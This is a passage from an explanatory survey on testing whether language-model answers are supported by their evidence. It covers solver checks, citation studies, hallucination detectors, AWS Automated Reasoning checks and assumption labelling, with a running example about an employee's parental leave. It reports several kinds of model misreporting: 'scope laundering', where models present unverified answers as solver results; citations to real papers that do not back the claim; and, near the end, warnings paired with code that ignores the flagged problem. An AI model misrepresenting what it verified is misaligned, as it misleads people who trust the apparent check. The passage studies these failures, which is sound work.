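Wang and colleagues call one version of this "scope laundering". The model presents an entailment or a contradiction as the solver's result, when running the solver gives "neutral". They found it in every model, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% if we leave out translations that produced no working program. This seems worse than an ordinary guess for anyone relying on the answer, because mentioning a solver suggests that somebody has checked it. The models also missed some entailments and contradictions that Z3 correctly derived, but much less often. The highest rate was 4.4%, for Claude.

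The case for letting the model judge the formulas is also weaker than it looks from Claude's score. This method beat Z3 with all five models, but it beat asking for the answer directly with only three. Even for Claude, the ranking is uncertain, because the published breakdown of errors for its formulas under Z3 adds up to only 12.0% of items, which would mean an accuracy of 88% rather than the reported 74.5%. If the breakdown is right, Z3 judged Claude's formulas more accurately than Claude did.

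Some of Z3's low scores come from programs that never worked. After three rounds of repairs, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable. A solver also can't check whether the formulas match the contract. One clause required each party to return materials on request, and the translation added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the agreement. Z3 will reason correctly from these invented premises, but a reader can inspect them because they are written down, unlike an assumption hidden in a direct answer.

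### Seeing a contradiction that isn't there

The same five models also labeled neutral claims as contradicted when they answered directly. Claude did so most often, on 10.5% of all items. Evidence doesn't contradict a claim just because a model can't see how both could be true, or because the claim goes further than the evidence. In the guidelines' example, the evidence is that a company may disclose information, and the claim is that it must. Permission to disclose doesn't establish a duty to, but both can be true.

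Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, studied a related mistake, declaring a whole set of statements inconsistent when they can all be true together. The experiments, which Bae ran in October 2026, used statements about one another's truth. A short example goes like this:

- A: B is true.
- B: C is false.
- C: A is false and B is true.

The puzzle has a solution, although it looks like a paradox. A's statement means that A and B have the same truth value, so C's statement amounts to saying that B is both false and true. C is therefore false, which makes B and A true. The puzzle is awkward because each truth value depends on another, so we have to work them out together.

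Bae's main test used 56 circular systems of four to six statements, each system with exactly one consistent assignment of truth values. The models could answer that a given statement was true, false or underdetermined, or that the system was inconsistent. Because each system had only one solution, the last two answers were always wrong. Every system also had a non-circular version with the same solution and nearly the same wording, in which fixed values replaced the references that created the circle. In the short example, C's statement would become "false and true are both the case", and one could then work out C, then B, then A.

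On average, four open models called the circular systems inconsistent 31.0 percentage points more often than the twins:

| Model | Circular systems called inconsistent | Non-circular twins called inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% |

The gap for Llama-3.2-11B was not statistically significant. Qwen, the most accurate of the four, rarely made the mistake, and stronger models might make it even less often. Bae tested no closed models or reasoning models.

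Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why the models call circular systems inconsistent. Bae restated each system as a list of constraints on ones and zeros, with the same solution and no mention of truth. The models got only 18% of these right, against 32% of the circular versions, but called them inconsistent 36.4 points less often. Their most common mistake was to answer "underdetermined". A model that can't solve a system seems more likely to call it inconsistent if the statements refer to one another's truth. Unfamiliar wording is also an unlikely cause, since all four models gave the circular text a higher probability per word than the twins.

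Bae found some support for this account inside the models. Bae used simple true and false sums to identify a direction in each model's internal activations that separates truths from falsehoods, then tried to read the queried statement's truth value from that direction. The non-circular twins scored 0.69 to 0.85, the circular systems 0.44 to 0.51, and the constraint lists 0.52 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The truth value was thus hard to find in both the circular systems and the constraint lists, but only the circular systems were often judged inconsistent. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a single direction may miss information that the model stores in some other form.

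The habit gives the right answer for "This sentence is false", which has no consistent truth value. When circular systems had no solution, the models correctly said so 64% of the time, compared with 16% when the same systems were written as lists of constraints. But if a company's leave rules refer to one another, such a model might still report a conflict between them when a single arrangement would satisfy them all.

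### Questions that the material only partly covers

Most people who ask an assistant a question don't mention entailment. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested what happens when the supplied material answers only part of such a question. Each of its five questions had three parts, for instance whether a visa applicant must pay the British health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. Each question came with six versions of the reference material, which covered different combinations of the parts. Mohammadi ran each of the 30 cases five times on two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

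Some versions made an unsupported conclusion tempting. In one, the material established that the applicant pays the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to healthcare as the applicant. It did not establish what the payment buys, so it did not support the conclusion that healthcare is free for all of them. The leave policy can mislead in a similar way, because it mentions leave and Dana is an employee.

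By default, Mohammadi told the models only that they were advisory assistants and that the material provided was their reference. Claude Haiku then made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama did so on 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say so where it didn't cover a part, Claude Haiku's rate fell to 0% and Llama's to 6%. Llama also became too cautious, withholding an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover, up from 1%. Claude Haiku never withheld an answer on those parts.

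The default rates are therefore a poor measure of what the models can do. Mohammadi concludes, plausibly, that they show how a model behaves when nobody has told it how to use the material. This behavior isn't obviously a fault. Mohammadi counted a claim as unsupported if the material didn't back it, even if it was true and the model had good evidence for it from training. A user who wants general advice may welcome such a claim. But the reader can't tell which sentences came from the material, and a visa rule that the model learned in training may since have changed.

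An instruction is not always enough, though. In the contract study, even the simplest prompt included an instruction to use only the text, and the models still labeled many neutral claims as entailed. Llama 3.1 8B did so too, although it followed Mohammadi's instruction on nearly all the uncovered parts. The kind of gap probably matters. A gap is easier to detect when the material contains nothing about a topic than when a clause almost establishes the claim and only a step is missing. A model that doesn't detect the missing step can't follow an instruction to leave it out.

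The mistakes that remained after Mohammadi's instruction fit this explanation. Most were answers about covered parts that overstated the material. The material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, and the answer gave 6.5 as the score needed. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a plain "no". Telling Dana "employees get parental leave" would be the same sort of mistake, because it omits the condition of a year's service.

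The measured rate of these mistakes depends heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku, acting as judge, found an added claim in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. When Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts, the labels matched Haiku's on 20 and Sonnet's on 22. The effect of the instruction is much more certain. Even with Sonnet as judge, the share of uncovered parts with unsupported claims fell from 85% to 2% for Claude Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

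### Real sources that do not support the claim

When a model searches the web for its own material, a reader can check each claim against the source the model cites. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models this way with 950 opening questions they wrote or collected about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, and the tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims. A judge model then looked up the sources, reading the full text where it could, and checked whether each one existed as described and supported the claim. For programming answers, it looked instead for software packages and functions that don't exist.

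Web search helped a great deal but left many errors. Averaged over the four subjects, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 in thinking mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which would probably do better, as newer and larger models generally did within the study. For example, without search or extended thinking, GPT-5 failed 71.8% of the time and GPT-5.2 failed 58.8%.

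For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted faulty citations separately from claims that the cited source didn't support. A claim can fail on both counts. Subtracting the faulty citations from all failures leaves the claims in the last column, which cite a real source that doesn't support them:

| Model | Faulty citation | Claim not supported by its citation | Sound citation, unsupported claim |
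|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the faulty citations for both models. It also halved the share of Claude's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them, but left GPT's share almost unchanged. These errors are hard to catch because the link leads to a real paper on the right topic, and a reader has to read the paper to discover that the claim isn't there. In one of the study's examples, a model said that a set of test questions covered time-sensitive knowledge and cited a real paper about them, but that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

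Part of the explanation may be that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so they may have been citing papers they had hardly read. GPT cited research papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedic pages, and Fan and colleagues think this probably accounts for much of the difference. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed 87.9% of the time with two human annotators about whether a source supported a claim, and they agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

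Outside programming, failures became more common as the conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next one, so a model can treat its own guess as evidence. If the policy requires a year's service for parental leave and the assistant has written "Dana gets parental leave", the conversation now implies that Dana has a year's service. A user's mistaken remark could have the same effect. In programming, failures became less common, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower and left less room for invention.

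Fan and colleagues also asked the models 350 short questions about either obscure but real things, such as little-known artworks and papers with few citations, or things they had made up. The models declined to answer more often when the thing didn't exist, and gave wrong answers more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure one leaves just enough to make a guess worth trying, particularly if training and scoring reward lucky guesses. Letting GPT-5.2 think before answering made it decline considerably more often, especially on the obscure questions, but thinking made DeepSeek's model decline less often.

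## How to test whether the evidence supports a claim

Checking an answer against its sources by hand can take longer than writing it, so developers often use a program instead. The program usually splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence relevant to each one, and classifies each claim as entailed, contradicted or undetermined.

Suppose the assistant writes, "Dana joined in 2022 and gets parental leave, which is fully paid." The program would split this into "Dana joined in 2022", "Dana gets parental leave" and "Parental leave is fully paid", and then search the company's documents. If it finds only a staff list that includes Dana's name and a leave policy that doesn't mention pay, all three claims are undetermined.

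A program can make mistakes before it classifies any claims. The policy entails "If Dana has a year's service, Dana gets parental leave", but a program that splits this sentence at the comma gets two claims that the policy doesn't support. If the search misses a personnel file with Dana's start date in it, "undetermined" is correct for the passages the program found, but wrong for the company's records as a whole. And a program that compares each claim with one passage at a time can't combine a policy in one document with a start date in another.

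### How accurate the checkers are

An entailment checker usually does the classifying. It is a model trained on pairs of texts to judge whether the first supports the second. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) compared several checkers on three collections of responses based on supplied sources. RAGTruth contains summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data. TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGBench contains short answers to factual questions.

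The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore, a trained checker | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck, a trained checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
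| Language model as judge (14 billion parameters) | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| Context removal | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |

The trained checkers are clearly useful on summaries but not much better than guessing on RAGBench. The language model did best on all three collections. It is small by current standards, so a stronger one would probably score higher. MiniCheck scored 0.831 on RAGTruth when given the whole source, but 0.792 when it compared each sentence with one piece of the source at a time, perhaps because some sentences draw on several pieces.

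A checker with an AUC above 0.8 can still raise many false alarms. About 13% of the RAGTruth sentences were unsupported (534 of 4,191). A checker that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 20% of the others would flag about 427 unsupported sentences and 731 supported ones, so nearly two thirds of its warnings would be mistaken. The proportion of mistaken warnings could be higher in everyday use, because Bouke chose the sample so that half the answers contained an unsupported sentence.

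These scores also don't show whether a checker can distinguish undetermined claims from contradicted ones, since both count as unsupported. The difference matters for the assistant's answer about Dana, which would need correcting if the evidence contradicted it but may only need a start date if the evidence leaves it undetermined.

### Removing the evidence

The context-removal method in the last row needs no trained checker. It takes a finished sentence and uses a language model to measure how probable the sentence is with the sources in the prompt and again without them. The model doesn't write anything new, and it needn't be the model that wrote the answer. For a sentence of n tokens, the score is

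gap = (1/n) Σ [log P(token | earlier text, sources) − log P(token | earlier text)].

A large gap means the sentence becomes much less probable without the sources, which suggests it came from them. A small gap suggests the model would have assigned the sentence about the same probability without them, so the method flags it. Researchers had already used this comparison to score whole answers. Bouke found that scoring each sentence separately works better, with an AUC of 0.745 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.690 when every sentence got the score of its whole answer.

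However, a sentence can depend on the sources without being supported by them. Suppose a user asks what benefits Dana has, and the assistant replies that Dana gets parental leave. The words "parental leave" are far more probable with the policy in the prompt than without it, so the gap may be large and the claim may pass. If the user had asked "Does Dana get parental leave?", the question would have made those words likely, and the same claim might show a small gap, even though the evidence about Dana is equally poor in both cases. Bouke lists as one of the method's weaknesses that it can miss an unsupported sentence on the same topic as the sources, because removing the sources can make that sentence less probable too.

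The opposite mistake occurs when a model has already learned the answer in training. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is a likely sentence with or without an encyclopedia article in the prompt, so the method may flag it as unsupported even if the article contains exactly that statement. This probably explains much of the poor result on RAGBench, although those sources were also the longest and Bouke had to cut many of them short.

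The method can also help a reader find the likely source of a sentence. Bouke divided each source into five pieces, removed them one at a time, and picked the piece whose removal made the sentence least probable. Three people checked the result for 120 supported sentences. The chosen piece fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and supported it at least partly in 82.5%.

The main attraction of context removal is that it needs little computation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it used about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation and still scored 0.717 on RAGTruth. But MiniCheck scored 0.831 with only about 1.7 times as much computation as context removal. The saving therefore matters mainly to someone who has no trained checker suited to their subject. Adding the context-removal scores to MiniCheck's full-source verdicts, or to the judge's, did not improve either.

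### Agreement among repeated answers

Another popular check, which doesn't use the sources, is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This makes sense when a model is guessing at random. If it gives Dana's start date as 2019, 2022 and 2024 in three attempts, it evidently has no good basis for any of them.

Agreement among the answers tells us much less. If the model makes the same unstated assumption every time, it will answer ten times out of ten that Dana gets parental leave, even though the policy doesn't support that answer. The repetition adds no independent support. At most, it shows what the model's parameters favour, which might be worth knowing if the training data is the evidence set. It doesn't show what follows from the policy in the prompt.

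*SymboUQ* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of this kind on puzzles about the positions of objects. It drew ten extra answers per puzzle from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and used their agreement to predict whether the model's original answer was right. Across five sets of puzzles, the AUCs ranged from 0.486 to 0.522, which is no better than guessing. This shows that a model can be consistently wrong, although a stronger model might make fewer systematic mistakes. The test also measured whether answers were correct, not whether evidence supported them.

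Removing contradictions has a similar limit. REFLEX, a system from 2023, collected a model's judgements on an answer and related statements, then used a solver to change the judgements that prevented consistency. Suppose a model labels "Dana has a year's service", "Dana gets parental leave" and "Dana started last month" as true. Rejecting the last statement removes the contradiction, but so does rejecting the first two. A solver can choose using the model's confidence in each statement, but if that confidence isn't based on Dana's records, the choice isn't either.

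### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a version of the logical test to companies that run language models on its cloud service. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how language models translate the question and answer into formulas, which a solver then compares with the company's rules. The solver's reasoning is sound, but the translation may contain errors.

The rules come from an uploaded document, such as a staff handbook, which the system also translates. One of AWS's examples happens to be about parental leave:

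(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

Under the rule, a full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. Suppose Dana is full-time, someone asks whether Dana can take parental leave, and the assistant says yes. The translation should contain one premise, isFullTime = true, and one claim, eligibleForParentalLeave = true. Given the rule and the premise, the claim can be either true or false, so the solver returns SATISFIABLE.

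The name "satisfiable" is a little confusing because in logic a satisfiable claim is one that can be true, which includes every claim that follows from consistent premises. Amazon uses the word more narrowly. The AWS reference page *AutomatedReasoningCheckSatisfiableFinding* defines the result as a claim that could be true or false depending on assumptions missing from the input. This is the same as the undetermined verdict when the evidence set consists of the policy and the translated premises.

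A SATISFIABLE finding can come with two scenarios, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. For Dana they might be:

- **True:** isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18, eligibleForParentalLeave = true.
- **False:** isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 1, eligibleForParentalLeave = false.

AWS recommends comparing the two scenarios to find the missing condition, which here is Dana's length of service. If the policy also required a form, a scenario could show the claim failing because the form was missing, even after Dana's length of service was known.

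But the comparison can fail if the rule runs in only one direction, as this formula does. The solver could then return a "true" scenario in which Dana has one month's service and is eligible anyway, and we would learn nothing by comparing it with the false one. Adding "and nobody else" to the rule solves this. If Dana is full-time, Dana must then have more than 12 months' service in every scenario where Dana is eligible, and 12 or fewer in every scenario where Dana isn't.

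The direction of the rule also changes the verdicts. If the assistant says that Dana, a full-time employee, gets leave, the definitions imply these results:

| Dana's service, according to the text | Rule as written | Rule with "and nobody else" |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |
| 18 months | VALID (entailed) | VALID |
| Exactly 12 months | SATISFIABLE | INVALID (contradicted) |
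| 3 months | SATISFIABLE | INVALID |

If the company's policy is the one in our example, the row for exactly 12 months shows a mistake in the formula. Someone who has completed 12 months has a year's service and should get leave, but the translation turned "a year" into "more than 12 months". The solver then makes valid deductions from the wrong rule.

### Where the translation can fail

A more serious mistake is to write eligibleForParentalLeave as a rule with no condition. The solver would then treat eligibility as a fact, and the claim about Dana would come out VALID even with no information about Dana's service. AWS warns against such rules. The system also produces a report that links each rule to the handbook statements that support it, so a personnel manager who can't read formulas can still check the rules.

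Ordinary wording can also cause translation errors. If the description of tenureMonths is just "How long the employee has worked", the translating models may not convert "2 years" to 24. AWS has several models translate the text independently and reports the share that agree as a confidence score. If too few agree, the result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. This catches wording that the models translate differently, but it is another test of agreement. If every model wrote tenureMonths = 2, the confidence score would be 1.0 even though the translation was wrong.

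Some parts of an answer may not translate into formulas. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student says that homework can be late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the result might be VALID, because a VALID finding covers only what the formulas capture. The checks report their findings without blocking the answer, so the software of the company using them has to decide what to do with the findings.

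The most awkward case in Dana's example is an assistant that makes up the missing premise. Suppose it invents the 18 months in the answer "Dana gets parental leave, having worked here for 18 months". In a nearly identical example, AWS counts the answer as VALID because 18 months is more than the year required. That is correct if the length of service is a premise. If the translation had treated the length of service as a claim, the result should have been SATISFIABLE, because the policy doesn't entail how long anyone has worked. An invented fact could therefore turn an undetermined answer into a VALID one. A company can prevent this by taking the length of service from its personnel records, not from the assistant's answer.

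### Chains of reasoning

The same difficulty arises whenever a model reasons in several steps, because each step can serve as a premise for the next. Yu and colleagues study this with a program that checks a model's reasoning about spatial puzzles line by line. The puzzle's description supplies the trusted facts. The program translates each line into a relation such as "left of" or "inside", and judges it against one of two evidence sets:

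- The **grounded context** contains the trusted facts, plus any earlier claims that the grounded context at that point entailed.
- The **assumed context** contains the trusted facts, plus every earlier claim that the program could translate, whether or not anything supported it.

Suppose the description doesn't mention how A, B and C are arranged, and the model reasons as follows:

| Claim | Verdict in the grounded context | Verdict in the assumed context |
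|---|---|---|
| A is left of B | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| B is left of C | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| A is left of C | Undetermined | Entailed |

The last claim follows from the two before it, but the model made those two up. An answer about Dana that starts from an invented joining date has the same structure.

A long argument can hide such a gap. One of the measures that Yu and colleagues use is the share of translated claims that receive a definite verdict, either entailed or contradicted. If a model starts with q unsupported premises and derives m consequences from them, the assumed context gives a score of

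m / (m + q).

With 2 unsupported premises and 18 consequences, the score is 18/20, or 0.9. In the grounded context, where none of the 20 claims is entailed, the score is 0. Adding more consequences can bring the first score arbitrarily close to 1 without any change in the evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that the measure shows how much of the reasoning their program could judge, not how well the trusted facts support it. The weakness arises because the program records a verdict for each claim but not which earlier claims the verdict relied on, which a truth maintenance system does record.

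To find out how often this matters, they took reasoning from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five sets of puzzles and judged 17,963 translated claims in both contexts. Only 2.4% of the "entailed" verdicts depended on an unverified earlier claim (1.2% to 5.8% across the sets), compared with 12.9% of the "contradicted" verdicts (9.4% to 28.7%).

A contradiction can depend on a guess. If the model guesses that A is left of B and later says that A is right of B, the later claim contradicts the guess, even though the puzzle may not determine either. Deleting the contradicted claim might then remove the true one. A bad guess can also hide a real contradiction. Once the model's claims conflict with the trusted facts, the assumed context is inconsistent, and the program marks everything after that point as impossible to evaluate. With the unverified claims removed, the share of contradicted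 claims rose from 7.3% to 9.5%.

The 2.4% figure is reassuring for these puzzles but shouldn't be generalized to other subjects. A puzzle usually describes the scene in some detail, so a model has less need to invent a premise than an assistant that lacks Dana's start date. The program also handles only a few kinds of spatial relation. When Mistral-7B reasoned in ordinary paragraphs, the program could translate 63% of the claims in one set of puzzles and 71% in another. Judged against reference labels, 81% to 87% of the program's "entailed" verdicts and 64% to 74% of its "contradicted" verdicts were correct.

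Yu and colleagues nevertheless prefer the assumed context. This makes sense for their purpose, which is to predict whether the final answer is right, because a model that contradicts itself has probably made a mistake somewhere. A version that used the grounded context kept about 78% of the improvement over combining other reliability scores. The grounded context is the right one for testing support, since a claim shouldn't gain support from a guess.

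### Claims that depend on earlier turns

In a conversation, the premises of a claim may be many messages back, and someone may have withdrawn them since. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a map of what each claim depends on. A language model reads every message and sorts its content into eight kinds of move, such as observing something, proposing a hypothesis, supporting it or revising it. An ordinary program then updates the map and marks each claim as active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

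To check a new statement, the program starts at the statement's entry in the map and follows the links back through everything it depends on. The statement counts as "grounded" only if every claim along the way is active or resolved. If the statement has no entry, it fails the check. The checking time grows in proportion to the size of the map, and the program doesn't need to call a language model again.

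Suppose a manager writes that Dana has worked at the company for eighteen months, and the assistant concludes that Dana gets parental leave. Ten messages later, the manager says that a different Dana has worked there for eighteen months. The program marks the original statement as abandoned. If the assistant then plans cover for Dana's leave, the check fails because the plan depends on the conclusion about leave, which depends on the abandoned statement.

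"Grounded" has a weaker sense here than in the puzzles. If the assistant had guessed that Dana had worked there for eighteen months, the program could have entered the guess as an active claim without any evidence. Everything that followed from it would have passed as grounded until somebody objected. The map is therefore closer to the assumed context, with withdrawn claims removed. It shows whether a statement relies on something that has been withdrawn, but not whether anyone had evidence for the statement to begin with.

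Under these rules, a claim can also fail the check when it still has enough evidence. Suppose the personnel file and the payroll records each show that Dana has a year's service, and the map links the claim to both. If the file turns out to be wrong, the claim fails because one of its links now leads to an abandoned record. Doyle's truth maintenance system would keep the claim, since the payroll records are sufficient support. Conversely, two active claims that depend only on each other pass, because the program checks their labels and finds nothing wrong. Doyle's system would reject both.

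He and colleagues tested the map mainly by asking models questions about facts that had changed. In one test, a long list of numbered facts included replacements for 35% to 40% of them, and five models had to answer from the current versions. When a search tool supplied the facts, the models answered 46% to 95% of the questions that needed a single fact and 4% to 13% of those that needed a chain of several. When the map supplied them, the figures were 94% to 98% and 64% to 74%. This is strong evidence that the map helps a model use current information, but only indirect evidence about how well the check would catch unsupported statements.

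As with Amazon's system, a lot depends on the translation. It was nearly perfect on text with clearly marked revisions, where GPT-4o recorded 4,355 of 4,361 withdrawn premises. Natural conversation was harder. He and colleagues wrote a 13-message exchange among engineers looking for a fault, and the best model identified exactly the right moves in only 63% of the messages, even with full instructions and the current state of the map. No model managed more than 50% on the four messages that changed the status of a claim or the set of ideas under discussion. These messages matter most because a missed withdrawal leaves every later conclusion marked as sound.

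### What containment in the evidence can certify

Several of these methods check whether an answer stays within what some body of evidence allows. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) works out what such a check can establish. The paper's impossibility results concern how a model combines its internal components. They hold only under particular conditions and don't rule out checking an answer against outside evidence.

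Let E be the evidence that someone has authorised, E* everything that the permitted rules of reasoning can derive from E, and K(r) the set of claims in a response r. The response is contained in the evidence if

K(r) ⊆ E*,

meaning that every claim in it is something the evidence yields. Karpowicz proves that whether this holds depends only on the response and on E*, so a checker doesn't need to know what is true in the world. If the response makes finitely many claims, and there is a procedure that can decide whether any given claim belongs to E*, then a program can carry out the whole check one claim at a time.

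Like entailment, containment is separate from truth. If the authorised documents list Australia's largest cities but don't mention its government, the answer "The capital is Canberra" is true but not contained in them. Comparing an answer with Dana's personnel file also would not have revealed that the clerk had typed the wrong year into the file.

Karpowicz also shows that a checker that gives the right verdict on every possible claim must have enough information to work out everything that belongs to E*. Agreement among repeated answers doesn't supply that information, which is another reason it can't replace a comparison with the evidence. A checker that handles only a limited range of claims needs less information.

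The theorem assumes that much of the practical work is already done. It starts with K(r), a finished set of claims, which a company would first have to translate from a paragraph of English. It also assumes a way to decide what belongs to E*, but no procedure can do that for every claim in unrestricted logic. Amazon's system limits the language of its rules to make the problem manageable, but it still sometimes returns TOO_COMPLEX.

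If only deductive rules are permitted, containment is also a stricter test than whether the evidence makes a claim more likely. The staffing report that nine in ten employees have a year's service makes "Dana gets parental leave" more likely, but the check would still reject that claim. It could accept "Nine in ten employees have a year's service", which may be what the assistant should have said.

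Another theorem in the paper states that an answer will be contained in the authorised evidence if every premise and intermediate contribution already belongs to that evidence, and the answer follows from them by the permitted rules. This is true, but it relies on a very strong assumption. Taken literally, the assumption doesn't even let a model use "Dana gets parental leave" as a step towards a further conclusion unless that sentence is already in the documents. One could relax it to allow any step that the evidence entails, and the conclusion would still hold, because whatever follows from members of E* is also in E*. But someone would still have to check that each step was entailed, and the theorem doesn't help with that when a model slips an unsupported premise such as "Dana has a year's service" into its reasoning.

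It also assumes that adding evidence never cancels an earlier conclusion, but under default rules it can. Karpowicz acknowledges that systems with such rules would need a more complicated definition of containment. A company that relies on default rules would have to repeat the check whenever its records change, even if the change only adds a fact.

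## Labelling unsupported claims

When a checker finds no support for "Dana gets parental leave", the assistant can still keep the sentence if it tells the reader that support is missing. It could do this by saying how likely the claim is, where it came from, or what assumptions it depends on.

### Three labels for one answer

Here is the answer about Dana with each label:

| Label | The assistant's answer | What the reader learns |
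|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | "Dana gets parental leave (about 70% likely)." | The odds, but not what they rest on or how to improve them |
| Source | "Employees with a year's service get parental leave (quoted from the policy). Dana has a year's service (no source). Dana gets parental leave (inferred from these)." | Which step lacks backing |
| Stated assumption | "Dana gets parental leave, assuming a year's service." | What to check, but not how likely it is to be true |

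A confidence level is most useful to someone who deals with many cases at once. A manager who is planning cover for 100 employees and knows nothing else about them can expect about 70 to qualify. The confidence level helps Dana much less, because Dana either has a year's service or doesn't. It also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on.

A source label shows the reader where an answer came from and where it is weak. If the assistant had picked up Dana's start date from a professional profile in its training data, it could label the date "recalled from training", and the personnel department would know that the date didn't come from its own files. The label "inferred" is riskier because it could mean either that the policy and a recorded start date entail the claim, or that the assistant guessed a start date and reasoned from there. The reader can tell which only if the label identifies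 the premises.

Stating the assumption turns an unsupported claim into a conditional one that follows from the policy. It gives the reader the same information as a tag in de Kleer's system, and Dana, who knows the start date, can immediately tell whether the assumption is true. But a strong enough assumption makes any claim defensible. For example, "Dana gets parental leave, assuming the company makes an exception" is just as correct but much less useful.

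The labels are also easy to combine: "The policy gives Dana parental leave after a year's service. About 70% of employees have worked that long, but I don't have Dana's start date."

### How often models state assumptions unprompted

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk from past records. One program had to help a child-welfare hotline estimate how likely a child is to be reported again within six months if nobody investigates. But staff had investigated some of the cases in the records, and those investigations may have changed what happened next. A program trained on all the records therefore predicts risk under the hotline's past decisions, rather than risk if nobody investigates.

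In one version of the task, the prompt included an instruction to train only on children nobody had investigated. That gives the right answer only under the assumption that investigated and uninvestigated children with the same recorded features would have fared alike without an investigation. Formally, Y(0) is independent of T given X, where X is a child's recorded features, T is whether there was an investigation, and Y(0) is the outcome without one. If staff investigated the calls that sounded worst, and the records don't show how a call sounded, the assumption is false and the program will underestimate the risk.

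The prompt didn't ask for assumptions. Among answers whose code followed a suitable procedure, these shares named at least one:

| Task | Models tested in August 2026 | Newer models, available in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| Healthcare costs | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Earnings without job training | 0.6% | 16.0% |
| All three | 2.4% (13 of 534) | 21.1% (95 of 450) |

Much of the improvement came from Claude Opus 5.5, which named an assumption in 29 of its 30 child-welfare answers. The other four newer models did so in 25 of 120. It seems that developers can teach models to state their assumptions, but most hadn't. The figures may understate how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the prompt specified the method here and a model might be less likely to defend a method it was given.

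The study also shows that models sometimes label a problem they could have fixed. When the prompt gave no hint about the effect of past decisions, the newer models often pointed out the problem and then wrote code that ignored it. This happened in 86 of 150 child-welfare answers, and 63 of those 86 warned explicitly that the code didn't predict risk without an investigation. The warning is honest, but the models were capable of writing suitable code, and did so in 448 of 450 answers across the three tasks when the prompt described in ordinary language how the decisions affected outcomes. Likewise, an assistant that can open Dana's personnel file should check the length of service instead of writing "assuming a year's service".

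Labelling choices matters because people tend to accept unlabelled ones. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which AI agents had arbitrary preferences about how to analyse data, and expert analysts accepted 86% of the agents' choices.

### Recovering silent assumptions from code

If a model doesn't state its assumptions, another program can try to recover them. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) does this for computer code. Suppose a developer asks for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. The request doesn't say how to store passwords, and the model picks MD5, a method that is no longer secure. The code passes its tests because correct passwords still work.

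Wu counts a proposition as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently. If the request is the evidence set, such an assumption is undetermined, just as "Dana has a year's service" is undetermined by the leave policy and the staff list.

The system works in four steps:

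1. A language model reads the request and the finished code, and lists every decision that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each.
2. The model turns the list into records that give each decision a description, a category such as error handling or security, and a severity.
3. An ordinary program matches words in each record against the structure of the code to find the lines that carry out the decision.
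4. The developer reviews the records and can change one, for example by replacing MD5 with the stronger method bcrypt. A model then rewrites only the linked lines.

Wu tested the extraction on 180 short programming tasks with a reference list of 676 assumptions. The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of reported assumptions that match the list, with recall R, the share of the list that the system finds:

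F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

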